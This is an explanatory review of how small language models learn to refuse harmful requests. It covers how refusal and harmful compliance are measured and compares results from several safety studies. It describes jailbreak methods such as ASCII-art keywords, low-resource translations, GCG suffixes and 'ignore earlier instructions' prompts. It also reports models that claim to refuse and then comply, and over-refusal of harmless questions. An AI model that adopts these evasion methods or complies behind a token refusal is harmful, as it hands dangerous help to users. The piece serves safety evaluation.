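# Missing refusal mechanisms in small language models and their effect on harmful output

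## Small language models and how a model learns to refuse

A language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time, and a small language model is one compact enough to run on a phone or a laptop. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Small models have roughly a hundred million to a few billion parameters, while the largest have hundreds of billions or more and need a data centre.

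Researchers have not agreed on a size limit for small language models. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of fitting such a model into a mobile app, sets the limit at 3 billion parameters. The security study *Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) sets it at about 4 billion, and the survey *Small Language Models* (2024) at 5 billion. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 7 billion, because most families of small models include a version of that size. The widest of these ranges, 100 million to 7 billion, covers nearly every model that safety researchers call small. However, parameter counts are becoming a poor guide to what fits on a device. In June 2026 Apple described two models that run on its own hardware. One has 3 billion parameters, and the other has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a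 time.

Small models run on smartwatches, phones, tablets, laptops and cheap servers. They cost little, and the user's data can stay on the device. They also spread quickly. The chat version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, had 2.4 million downloads in a single month on Hugging Face, where developers publish most open models. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without a company screening requests or answers.

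Some small models refuse a plainly harmful request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, while others of about the same size answer it. *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*, a model page from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), compares small models on a safety score where higher is safer. SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) scores 52.4, Gemma 3 1B scores 70.2 and OLMo 2 1B scores 87.6. Ai2's previous model of the same size scored 52.0.

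### From base model to assistant

OLMo 2 1B is a convenient example because Ai2 has published scores for each stage of its later training. It starts as a base model, which learns only to continue text and has no settled habit of answering requests, let alone declining them. If someone types in a question about picking locks, the model may answer it or may produce five more questions about locks, because either can follow such a question on the web.

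The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers show the model many requests, each paired with a good answer, and adjust its parameters so that it produces similar answers. The result is an instruction-tuned model. Ai2 used its own variant of Tülu 3, a public training collection that mixes safety examples with mathematics, coding and ordinary chat. In the safety examples, the request is harmful and the good answer is a refusal.

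An instruction-tuned model is meant to receive each request inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's and assistant's turns begin. For OLMo 2 1B, the software puts one marker before the request and another after it, and the model writes its answer after the second marker.

Preference training follows SFT. Developers supply pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other, and train the model towards the better one. Ai2 used a common method called direct preference optimization (DPO), and finished with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

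The safety score was highest after SFT, at 93.2. It fell to 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 after reinforcement learning, while the model's average over all tests rose from 36.9 to 42.7. Ai2 gives no score for the base model, so these figures alone cannot show that SFT taught the model to refuse.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the published stages of a larger related model, OLMo 3 7B, on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. SFT lowered that rate to 3.0%. DPO raised it again, and the final assistant's rate was 3.9%. On a second test set, AILuminate, the unsafe rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after SFT and ended at 9.8%. Latif and colleagues also tested five versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT. Their unsafe rates on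 SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%, depending on what the training rewarded, all well above the 3.0% reached after SFT. The base model did not necessarily refuse the other 61% of requests, because base models often fail to recognize a prompt as a request. Wang and colleagues left base models out of their study for this reason.

The clearest evidence on how later training stages affect refusals comes from Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They trained an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B a little further on ordinary web text, then gave it SFT on 100,000 examples that included refusals. Next they applied DPO with 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used general-purpose dataset. Although the DPO stage was not meant to reduce refusals, it lowered the refusal rate by an average of 32 percentage points across three sets of harmful requests.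 The rate fell by 12 points on the set with the most blatant requests and by 52 points on XSTest, which also contains harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

Models normally learn to refuse during SFT, provided that the SFT data contain refusals, and later training can weaken this behavior even when its data appear harmless. The size of the effect must depend on the data, since Ai2's own DPO stage lowered the safety score by only about three points, though that score and a refusal rate are different measures.

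### Three things called a refusal mechanism

When someone says that a small model "lacks a refusal mechanism", the phrase can mean any of three things.

A missing refusal mechanism can mean that the model never had refusal training, a stage whose data or reward teaches it to decline harmful requests. Readers can check this claim about the model's history in the developer's documentation or, better, in the training data.

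It can also mean that the network has no internal refusal mechanism. Such a mechanism is activity inside the network that causes refusals, so changing that activity changes whether or how the model refuses. Checking for one takes an experiment on the network itself, because documentation cannot settle the question. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports an experiment of this kind, in which adding a particular pattern to a model's internal state made it refuse harmless requests, including one about the benefits of yoga.

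A missing refusal mechanism can also mean that the model has no external filter. Such a filter is often a guard model, a separate classifier that reads requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. Commercial chat services commonly have a filter. Ai2 warns that OLMo 2 has "limited safety training" and comes without the response filtering that ChatGPT has. Wang and colleagues point out that a filter is hard to add on personal devices because memory and computing power are scarce. The guard model that Yi and colleagues tested has 8 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest small model they studied.

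A language model can be protected by an external filter without having learned to refuse. In an invented example, a company builds a 1-billion-parameter model called Larch for a recipe app. It fine-tunes Larch on cooking conversations that contain no refusals, and nothing inside the network produces one. On the company's server, a separate guard model screens every request and blocks anything about poisoning people. Users who try such a request get a polite notice and assume that Larch refused. The company then publishes Larch's parameters, and someone who runs the model on a laptop, without the guard model, types the same request and gets an answer.

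### Measuring refusal and harm

Suppose testers give a model 200 harmful requests. It refuses 120 of them and gives harmful help with 50. For the remaining 30, it produces something else, perhaps a garbled sentence or a harmless answer to an unrelated question.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, here 120 out of 200, or 60%. The harmful compliance rate is the share that get a harmful answer, here 50 out of 200, or 25%. Most papers call this second figure the attack success rate, even when the testers ask plainly and use no attack. The remaining 15% of requests get neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) likewise notes that, under its own labels, a response judged to contain no harmful assistance is not necessarily a refusal.

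The testers also need to measure how often the same model refuses harmless requests. If it declines 20 out of 250, its over-refusal rate is 8%. This third rate is necessary because a model could get a perfect score on the other two, with a refusal rate of 100% and a harmful compliance rate of zero, by refusing everything, which would make it useless.

Researchers define refusal differently. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a refusal only when the model objects that the request is harmful, unsafe or disallowed, and reports statements such as "I don't have the tools for that" separately. A broader definition includes any answer that declines a request the model has understood, with or without a reason. The broader definition suits small models better because a curt "I can't help with that" withholds harmful information just as well as a reasoned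 objection. However, it makes it harder to tell whether a model is unwilling or unable to answer.

Three test sets turn up again and again:

- AdvBench is a list of harmful instructions, 520 by Wang and colleagues' count and 500 by Yi and colleagues'.
- StrongREJECT has 313 harmful questions, most of them written by hand, on subjects that AI companies' usage policies forbid.
- XSTest pairs 200 harmful requests with 250 safe ones that resemble them, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) follows the usual practice of computing over-refusal on the 250 safe ones alone.

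### The argument about small models

The case that small models are dangerous because they lack a refusal mechanism, and that developers could fix this, has four premises:

1. Many small models had little or no refusal training.
2. They therefore lack the internal mechanism that produces refusals.
3. They therefore produce more harmful output.
4. Training can supply what is missing at a bearable cost.

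The first premise is documented for some models. *zephyr-7b-beta*, Hugging Face's documentation for its influential chat model of that name, describes SFT on conversations generated by ChatGPT, followed by DPO on UltraFeedback. The developers removed the "in-built alignment" of these datasets because doing so raised the model's score on a chat benchmark. They add that the model is therefore likely to "generate problematic text when prompted to do so". TinyLlama's developers used the same method for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and their description mentions no safety data. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, training on UltraFeedback reduced refusal by 32 points, so a model built this way is unlikely to learn to refuse during DPO if it did not learn to during SFT.

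The training of many other models is poorly documented. Wang and colleagues list the training data of the Qwen, Gemma and Llama 3.2 models as "unknown". Missing documentation does not show that a developer skipped refusal training, and the high safety scores of some of these models suggest that their developers included it.

Yi and colleagues offer a rival explanation for why small models might refuse less, arguing that limited size itself leads them to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. If they are right, more refusal training will help only up to a point. If the cause is missing refusal training, a model with 1 billion parameters could refuse about as reliably as a much larger one. The gap between Ai2's two models of the same size favours the missing-training explanation, although the two differ in more than their safety data.

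The "therefore" in the second premise is the weakest step. A model can encounter refusals without deliberate refusal training, for instance in web text or in conversations copied from a larger assistant, and may develop some internal mechanism for refusing from them. Refusal training can also fail to produce such a mechanism if it leaves only a habit of opening with an apology. The third premise also assumes that a model that fails to refuse can give a harmful answer that someone could use. That assumption is fair at 7 billion parameters but doubtful at 135 million, the size of the smallest models that Wang and colleagues tested.

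Whether the drawbacks of refusal training are "bearable", as the fourth premise puts it, depends on who bears them. The training can make a model decline harmless requests or do worse at other tasks, and the Zephyr developers considered the second drawback serious enough to remove the alignment. In Ai2's comparison, however, OLMo 2 1B averages 37.7 on the nine tests other than safety, level with Qwen 2.5 1.5B and ahead of the other small models listed, and its safety score is ten points higher than Qwen's. These are finished products from different developers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of refusal training, but it does show that a model with about a billion parameters can refuse well and still match similar models on other tests.

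## Telling a refusal from a failure to answer

In the invented test above, 30 of the 200 harmful requests got neither a refusal nor harmful help. Small models produce a lot of output like this, and most safety scores count it as safe. Counting it as safe is reasonable for measuring only whether the model gave out harmful information, but misleading for measuring whether it has learned to refuse, because a model that writes nonsense in reply to one version of a request may give a usable answer to another.

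As a harmless example, suppose a publisher trains a small model to keep the endings of its detective novels secret, and testers ask it in Hindi who committed the murder.

| Outcome | What the testers see |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I won't give away the ending." |
| Deflection | "My Hindi isn't good enough to answer that." |
| Misunderstanding | A list of popular detective novels |
| Unusable text | "The ending the ending is who of the" |
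| Empty reply | The run finishes, but the model has written nothing |
| Timeout | The testers' software stops waiting before an answer arrives |

All six outcomes protect the ending, but only the refusal shows that the model is keeping a secret.

Some outputs are hard to classify as refusals or failures to answer. A model that says it can't understand a request in Hindi may be telling the truth, or it may understand the request and be using the language as an excuse, in which case it has refused. If it gives a vague reply such as "detective novels often end with a surprise", it could be avoiding a spoiler or it could not know the ending. An empty reply could come from a filter. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models with 8 billion parameters or more, and in 2% of cases a safety filter blocked the request before the model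 replied. A timeout doesn't show whether the model would have refused, since a slow computer can cause one.

### When the disguise confuses the model

Yi and colleagues found three small models that appeared safer under some adversarial prompts, which are meant to make models less safe. TinyLlama gave harmful answers to 63.8% of plain harmful requests but to only 8.9% under ArtPrompt, a method that replaces the key word with a picture of it built from typed characters. When the researchers translated requests into languages with little training text, MobileLLaMA's rate fell from 30.8% to 7.5% and MobiLlama's from 21.0% to 8.2%.

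Instead of refusing, the models had often written meaningless phrases unrelated to the prompt. Yi and colleagues concluded that the models could not decode the picture or read the language. TinyLlama's other results fit this explanation. Its harmful compliance rate rose to 72% under GCG, which adds a string of odd characters after the request but leaves the request readable. The effect also depends on the model, since MobileLLaMA's rate under ArtPrompt was 31.9%, about the same as for plain requests.

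Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing in better-known models in *JailMeter*. They applied 11 disguises to 60 harmful questions and tested the resulting prompts on 12 models from the Llama and GPT series. An attack counted as successful only if the model understood the harmful question and answered it completely. By this standard, smaller models sometimes looked safer than larger ones because they failed to follow long, multi-step prompts and wrote incoherent or off-target answers. Larger models could follow the instructions, so when a disguise got past their refusal training, the attacker received a useful answer.

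Huang and colleagues also found that some attack methods rewrite a request so heavily that its meaning changes, and the model answers a different question. A low score under disguised prompts can therefore mean that the model correctly refused, that it was too weak to answer, or that the disguise changed the request.

### What non-harmful answers contain

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, published in October 2026, gives the most detailed breakdown of non-harmful answers. Models in the study received a harmful request in English and the address of a web page containing harmful help, which they could open or decline to open. In one part of the study, the page was in another language and the instructions required an answer in that language. A judge model, which labels other models' answers, then sorted the answers that an earlier judge had marked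 as non-harmful.

Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave 200 such answers in Chinese and Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% were language deflections or failures to produce a usable answer, and the remaining 8.5% contained some harmful material after all. The 51.5% includes vague answers, which may have been deliberate. Without them, the figure falls to 34.5%, so failures outnumber refusals only if vague answers count as failures.

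Larger models refused much more clearly. The table gives shares of the non-harmful answers in each language. The commercial models are two versions of Claude, one of Gemini and one of GPT.

| Models | Refusals, Chinese | Refusals, Hindi | Deflections and failures, Chinese | Deflections and failures, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with 3–14 billion parameters | 50.5% | 30.5% | 36.8% | 64.7% |
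| Two with 27–31 billion parameters | 79.0% | 71.2% | 6.2% | 17.0% |
| Four commercial models | 76.6% | 77.9% | 17.5% | 14.8% |

The middle row combines two models that differ widely. Refusals made up over 90% of Qwen 3.5 27B's non-harmful answers in both languages. For Gemma 4 31B, the share was 45.5% in Chinese and 17.6% in Hindi, and many of its other answers contained harmful material. The Gemma figures are based on only 39 answers, but they show that a large model's answers can also be labelled "non-harmful" without being refusals.

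A second experiment in the study tests more directly whether a model's failure to understand a request can be mistaken for safety. This time the researchers kept the page in English and translated the request into Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Among answers that the 3–14 billion group gave after opening the page, the harmful share fell from 64.3% with English requests to 52.7% with translated ones. Refusals stayed at about a quarter of all answers while failures rose from an estimated 8.2% to 22.0%, so the models had not become more careful.

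The researchers also asked each model, separately, to summarize the translated requests in English. As a group, the models identified the goal of almost every English request but only about a third of those in the four other languages. Excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text, harm fell from 63.8% to 53.7% on the requests the models had not understood and rose from 67.9% to 71.0% on those they had. This is strong evidence that the apparent gain in safety came from poor comprehension.

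Even in English-only tests, failures still made up 23.8% of the group's non-harmful answers, compared with 5.5% for the commercial models.

These percentages are not a reliable guide to small models in general. Two of the four models in the group, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, have more than 7 billion parameters, and models are rarely given a page full of harmful help. No human checked how the judge sorted refusals from failures. The separate comprehension test supports the direction of the result, so the direction is easier to trust than the exact size.

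### Ten models and six perfect scores

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, show how much information a score of zero can leave out. They tested ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 94 prompts from Reddit, GitHub, research papers and public datasets. Many of the prompts told the model to ignore its earlier instructions or to play a character without restrictions. A judge model marked an answer as "vulnerable" if it went along with the prompt's aim, and people checked a subset of the labels. The researchers then tested six of the models on 73 jailbreak prompts.

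| Model | First test: vulnerable answers out of 94 | Second test: completed runs out of 73 | Second test: vulnerable answers | Vulnerable share of completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67 (71.3%) | 55 | 8 | 14.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59 (62.8%) | 53 | 49 | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 32 (34.0%) | 55 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29 (30.9%) | 42 | 7 | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 52 | 36 | 69.2% |
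| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 0 | 0 | no result |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | not tested | | |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0 | not tested | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0 | not tested | | |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | not tested | | |

In the first test, all four models under 2 billion parameters gave vulnerable answers and none of the six larger ones did. Four families appear in two sizes, and in every one the smaller model failed and the larger model scored zero. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude from this test that model size alone does not explain safety. They cite Qwen3, where the 4B model scored zero and the 1.7B model 71%, and Gemma 3, where the 4B model scored zero and the 1B model 63%, but these examples support the opposite conclusion.

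The paper is right that size cannot explain the differences among the four smallest models. Qwen3 1.7B is the largest of the four and did worst, and Gemma 3 1B failed about twice as often as Llama 3.2 1B. The neat division between these four and the larger models doesn't prove that size is the cause either, since a developer may give its larger models more or better refusal training.

Some of the zero vulnerability scores may not reflect refusals. Phi-3 3.8B and Mistral 7B frequently returned empty replies, which the scoring treated as non-vulnerable. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the empty replies to "hard safety gating", a block that acts before the model starts to write, but they did not test this explanation. A model running locally can also return nothing because of a wrong chat template or a badly set length limit. The gating explanation is especially doubtful for Mistral 7B because,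 as they note, its documentation contains little about safety training. The zeros for DeepSeek-R1 7B and Llama 3.2 3B are better evidence of refusal because these models more often refused in words.

In the second test, the results no longer divide by model size. Llama 3.2 3B, which had a perfect score in the first test, gave vulnerable answers in 36 of its 52 completed runs, compared with 7 of 42 for Llama 3.2 1B. The smaller model may have given fewer vulnerable answers because it could not follow the more complex prompts, but the published figures cannot confirm this because they put its refusals and its failures to answer in the same column.

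Qwen3 4B completed none of its 73 runs. Twelve timed out, and the results do not explain the other 61. This failure is odd because the researchers say they limited the second test to models that ran stably. Counting only vulnerable answers would make Qwen3 4B look like the safest of the six models, even though there is no evidence that it is safe.

Timeouts distort the other scores too. Jaiswal and colleagues divide by all 73 prompts, including those that timed out, which gives Gemma 3 1B a vulnerability rate of 67%, although it gave vulnerable answers in 92.5% of the runs it completed. Excluding timeouts can also change the ranking of models. Qwen3 1.7B has a slightly higher rate than Llama 3.2 1B when timeouts are included (11.0% against 9.6%), but a slightly lower one when they are excluded (14.5% against 16.7%).

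### Phrase matching and judge models

The oldest way to count refusals automatically is phrase matching. A program searches each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and treats any answer without one as compliance. The method takes little computation, and anyone can repeat it exactly.

Searching for refusal phrases works badly on small models, because nonsense contains none and so counts as a successful attack. Yi and colleagues noticed that irrelevant answers were inflating their attack success rates, and they switched to a judge model, Llama Guard 3, which marks such answers as harmless. This is why TinyLlama scored 8.9% under ArtPrompt. The judge estimated harm better, but neither method counted refusals.

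Phrase matching can also fail with fluent models. Huang and colleagues collected 330 answers by GPT-4o mini to disguised harmful requests, leaving out any that contained a common refusal phrase. A phrase matcher would count all 330 as successful attacks. The paper's accuracy figures suggest that human labelers counted only about 73 as complete answers to the harmful question.

Refusals by newer models are also harder to detect from their wording. Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in 0–4% of refusals by the companies' early 2026 models. About a tenth of all refusals in the study were implicit, with no phrase that directly declined the request. Some models also announced a refusal and then did what the user asked. A list of refusal phrases compiled in 2024 would mislabel many of these answers.

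Judge models can assess an answer's meaning, but their quality varies widely. On the 330 answers, eight existing evaluation methods agreed with the human labels between 29% and 81% of the time. These figures can also overstate a judge's quality. One method, which combined a phrase filter with a version of Llama Guard, identified none of the successful attacks but still reached 78% accuracy because most of the attacks had failed. If Llama Guard 3 has a similar weakness, Yi and colleagues' rates for disguised prompts are too low.

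JailMeter, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, reached 97%. It splits an answer into pieces, keeps those that bear on the original question and judges only those, so that the clutter created by a disguise does not affect the verdict. The result still depends on which model does the judging. JailMeter caught 94.5% of the successful attacks with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but 6.9% with Qwen 2.5 7B. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on JailMeter's own judgments, it caught 90.4%, so a small model can do this work if it is trained for it.

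All these methods measure whether an attack succeeded. To learn whether a model refused, testers have to ask the judge for more than "harmful" or "harmless". Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label both what each model did and what reason it gave for not complying. In a sample of answers, its labels matched human labels for the action in 95 of 100 cases and for the reason in 72 of 77. Those answers came from models with at least 8 billion parameters, and a judge may do worse on the broken sentences of a model with 1 billion.

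### What a test of a small model must record

Testers should first record whether each run finished. They should count timeouts and software errors separately, exclude them from the refusal and harmful compliance rates, and keep another count for empty replies. They should also publish the chat template, time limit and length limit, since a mistake in any of these can prevent an answer the model would otherwise have given.

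The labels for runs that produced text should separate refusals, deflections, misunderstandings, unusable text, harmful answers and answers too vague to classify. People should check a sample of the judge's labels for each small model, because a judge that labels fluent refusals accurately may mislabel garbled ones.

Labels alone cannot show why a model failed to answer, so testers also need to know what the model can do. They can ask it in a separate run to restate the request, as the October 2026 researchers did, or put a harmless question into the same disguise or language. If TinyLlama cannot read the word "bread" in a picture made of typed characters, its failure to answer a harmful question in that form is not evidence that it refused.

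Under these rules, the entry for Qwen3 4B in the second test by Jaiswal and colleagues would read "73 attempted, 0 completed", with no safety score.

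## How often small models answer harmful requests

The broadest results on direct requests come from Wang and colleagues at Zhejiang University, who reported in March 2025 on 63 instruction-tuned models from 15 families. They asked each model the same 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 categories, without disguising them. They turned off random sampling so that repeating the test would give the same answers. A classifier from HarmBench, a widely used safety test, then labelled every answer safe or unsafe.

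On these direct requests, 24 of the 63 models gave harmful answers more than half the time, and 17 gave them less than 20% of the time. The highest rate was 77.1%, for MobileLLaMA 1.4B, and the lowest was 8.6%, for two Qwen models. The table shows four well-known models from across that range.

| Model | Harmful answers out of 70 | Harmful compliance rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama Chat v1.0 (1.1B) | 50 | 71.4% | 60–81% |
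| SmolLM2 1.7B | 31 | 44.3% | 33–56% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 21.4% | 13–32% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9 | 12.9% | 7–23% |

The last column gives ranges because each model was asked only 70 questions, so a single answer moves its rate by 1.4 percentage points. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of questions. For a rate of 50% on 70 questions, it gives 11.7 points either way. The ranges come from Wilson's version of the formula, which works better for rates near 0% or 100%.

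The ranges for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B overlap heavily, so the six-question gap between them is weak evidence that Qwen is safer. TinyLlama's range is too far above both for luck to explain the gap. However, the formula treats the 70 questions as a random sample of similar ones, so a test with a different mix of subjects could give a rate well outside these ranges.

The count of 24 models would also change with a slightly different cutoff or if related models were left out. Three of the 24 just passed the halfway mark, with 36 harmful answers out of 70, and two other models just missed it with 34. Six of the 24 are successive releases of TinyLlama. Without the TinyLlama family, the share falls from 38% (24 of 63) to 32% (18 of 56). Both figures are shares of published models, some of which few people use.

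### Questions a model may not be meant to refuse

Wang and colleagues used 14 categories drawn from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. Nine cover things that most people would expect an assistant to decline, such as fraud, malware, physical harm and hate speech. The other five are legal opinions, financial advice, health consultations, political lobbying and government decisions.

A usage policy sets terms for a company's customers. A company can forbid customers from running an automated legal practice on its model without wanting the model to refuse every legal question. Developers also differ in what they prohibit. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists five kinds of content that its safety policies are meant to prevent: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Legal opinions, financial advice and lobbying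 are not on the list. A model trained to follow that policy could work as its developer intended and still "fail" many of the questions.

These categories raise the figures. Nearly every model family scored close to 100% on political lobbying and government decisions. Financial advice fell in the middle, while pornography and hate speech had some of the lowest rates. The category averages seem to include disguised prompts, so they do not give an exact correction for the direct-request rates.

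The disputed categories contain 25 of the 70 questions, so they can account for at most 35.7 percentage points of a model's score. TinyLlama gave 50 harmful answers. Even if 25 of them were in the disputed categories, it answered at least 25 of the other 45 questions (56%). The same calculation gives a minimum of 6 of the 45 (13%) for SmolLM2 1.7B and 11 (24%) for each of the 24 models that scored above 50%. For Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B the minimum is zero, because all their harmful answers could have been about disputed subjects such as lobbying and personal finance.

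The high rates are therefore good evidence that refusal is missing, but the low rates may be weak evidence either way. This could also explain why no model scored below 8.6%, although Wang and colleagues describe the direct-request rates of the most robust families as close to zero.

### Why a second study found lower rates

Yi and colleagues tested 13 small models on five sets of direct requests: AdvBench, StrongREJECT, the harmful part of XSTest, MaliciousInstruct, and a collection of forbidden questions covering 13 scenarios. MaliciousInstruct has 100 questions, which ChatGPT mostly wrote and people revised.

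Most of the models refused reliably. The Llama, Phi, MiniCPM and Qwen models generally complied with around 10% of harmful requests or fewer, and a model that did well on one set tended to do well on the other four. TinyLlama, MobileLLaMA and MobiLlama complied more often. The rates are lower than the Zhejiang team's for nearly every model that both teams tested.

| Models | Wang and colleagues | Yi and colleagues |
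|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, Phi-3 and 3.5, MiniCPM, Qwen 2.5 (up to 4B) | 9–27%, except one MiniCPM version at 46% | generally around or below 10% |
| TinyLlama (v1.0 in the first study) | 71% | 64% |
| MobileLLaMA | 71–77% | 31% |
| MobiLlama | 53–64% | 21% |

The disputed categories explain only part of the difference. MobileLLaMA's two versions gave 50 and 54 harmful answers in the Zhejiang test, so each must have answered at least 56% of the 45 undisputed questions, while Yi and colleagues recorded 31%.

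The choice of judge is a likely reason for the rest. The HarmBench classifier checks whether an answer fulfills the harmful request. Llama Guard 3, which Yi and colleagues used, checks an answer against a fixed list of hazards and labels it safe if it fits none of them.

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured rate. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) had two judge models label the same answers from 20 models. On average, gpt-oss-safeguard marked 25% of the answers unsafe, while Llama Guard 4, a later version of the judge that Yi and colleagues used, marked 4%. Llama Guard's policy had no category for several of the harms in the test, including manipulation and harassment, so the gap would probably be smaller on a test such as AdvBench. The two judges still ranked the models in almost the same order.

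The Zhejiang study and the study by Yi and colleagues also rank the models in broadly the same order. TinyLlama, MobileLLaMA and MobiLlama do badly in both, and the Llama, Phi and Qwen models do much better. This division is easier to trust than any single percentage because it appears in both studies.

Finer rankings are much less reliable. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters on five widely used test suites. A model that did well on one suite could rank much lower on another. In the suites that scored harm, judges scored each answer 0 for harmful, 0.5 for ambiguous or 1 for safe, and so many answers were ambiguous that the rankings depended on how the researchers counted them. Average scores don't show how many answers were ambiguous, since a model that refuses half of all requests and complies with the rest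 scores 0.5, the same as a model that writes only gibberish.

Rankings were more stable on Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short, obviously unsafe prompts. AirBench, whose prompts are longer and framed around company policies and regulations, produced more ambiguous answers. This is a good reason to test small models on short, direct requests first, as both 2025 studies did.

### Results for newer models

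Both studies cover models released by early 2025. The newer results are generally better, but few come from direct requests alone.

*SSP-Bench* generates new safety tests so that a model cannot do well by having seen the questions in training. Deniz and colleagues started from documented AI incidents and existing collections of harmful prompts, had a language model write new requests, and kept 1,768. About half are reworded variants, and some put the request inside a story or a hypothetical case. The researchers also favoured difficult prompts on which models disagreed. The resulting rates are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often a model would answer harmful requests in ordinary use.

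A second part of the benchmark measures over-refusal with 684 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as the history of a massacre.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Harmless questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 1.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.3% | 1.3% |

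The small models in this table gave fewer unsafe answers than the large ones. Deniz and colleagues read some of the Gemma answers and found that the 27B model often opened with an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full. In one published example, a user asked how to get a post past a website's moderators. The 27B model listed workable techniques with sample wording, while the 1B model offered only general advice on phrasing, which the judge marked safe. The 1B model may therefore have given fewer unsafe answers partly because its answers were vague.

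Qwen 3.5 4B had the lowest unsafe rate in the table, but it declined more than a fifth of the harmless questions, while Gemma 3 4B declined almost none. Which model is better depends on who will use it.

The Gemma 3 models may have faced different prompts from the rest. The published percentages for cyber threats are consistent with a total of 151 prompts for the other 20 models but 118 for the four Gemma 3 models, and other categories show similar mismatches. This makes comparisons between Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 less certain than they appear in the table, though it doesn't affect comparisons within the Gemma 3 family.

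Second, the paper's results contradict each other. Gemma 3 27B has a safe rate of 85.5% in the headline figures but 13.5% in the comparison of judges, even though both figures come from the same main judge. The paper does not explain the difference. The two results for Qwen 3.5 4B are much closer, at 1.4% and 2.7% unsafe answers.

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (October 2026) also reports low rates of harmful answers for two recent small models. Each model received 2,100 inputs, many of them in unusual spellings or encodings. Gemma 3 4B gave harmful answers to 2.9% of the inputs and Llama 3.2 3B to 1.4%. Both often failed to understand the encoded inputs, but 79% of Gemma's responses and 70% of Llama's were safe.

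Mistral 7B, an older model, gave harmful answers to 50% of the same inputs and to 91% of the baseline requests. This makes it unlikely that the model refused all 94 jailbreak prompts in the test by Jaiswal and colleagues, where its perfect score was already in doubt because it often returned empty replies.

Newer generations also show signs of progress, although the clearest comparison involves models slightly above the small range. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with software tools, such as paying a bribe. Each task has a harmless twin, such as paying an authorized invoice, which shows whether the model can do that kind of task at all. Qwen3 8B took the harmful action in 58 of 110 cases, while Qwen 3.5 9B, from the next generation, did so in 6. This drop is not simply due to lower capability, because the newer model still completed 99 of the 110 harmless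 tasks, against 105 for the older one.

Google DeepMind states that its Gemma 4 models, released in 2026, produced "minimal policy violations" at every size when testers ran them without safety filters. It also describes major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, while keeping unjustified refusals low. It gives no rates, numbers of prompts or separate results for the smallest models, E2B and E4B, which are the most likely to run without a filter. When compressed for phones, their parameters need only about 0.8 and 2.3 gigabytes of memory.

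TinyLlama and several other small models from 2023 and 2024 answer most harmful requests, but these results do not support the same claim about current small models in general. People can still download the older models and build on them.

### How much harm the answers can do

A harmful compliance rate counts a detailed plan and a useless one equally, so Wang and colleagues also examined the quality of the answers their classifier had marked harmful. One measure was repetition, the share of three-word sequences that recur within an answer. It exceeded 0.3 for the TinyLlama, MobileLLaMA, MobiLlama, SmolLM, Fox and Dolly families and reached 0.8 for Dolly.

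The researchers read these answers and found that many repeated one idea in slightly different words. When asked for ways to injure people, one version of TinyLlama repeated a single obvious method without any detail. The classifier correctly labeled this answer harmful, but the answer would have given the user no new information. Most of the model families with the highest compliance rates also produced repetitive answers, so their rates overstate how much practical help they gave.

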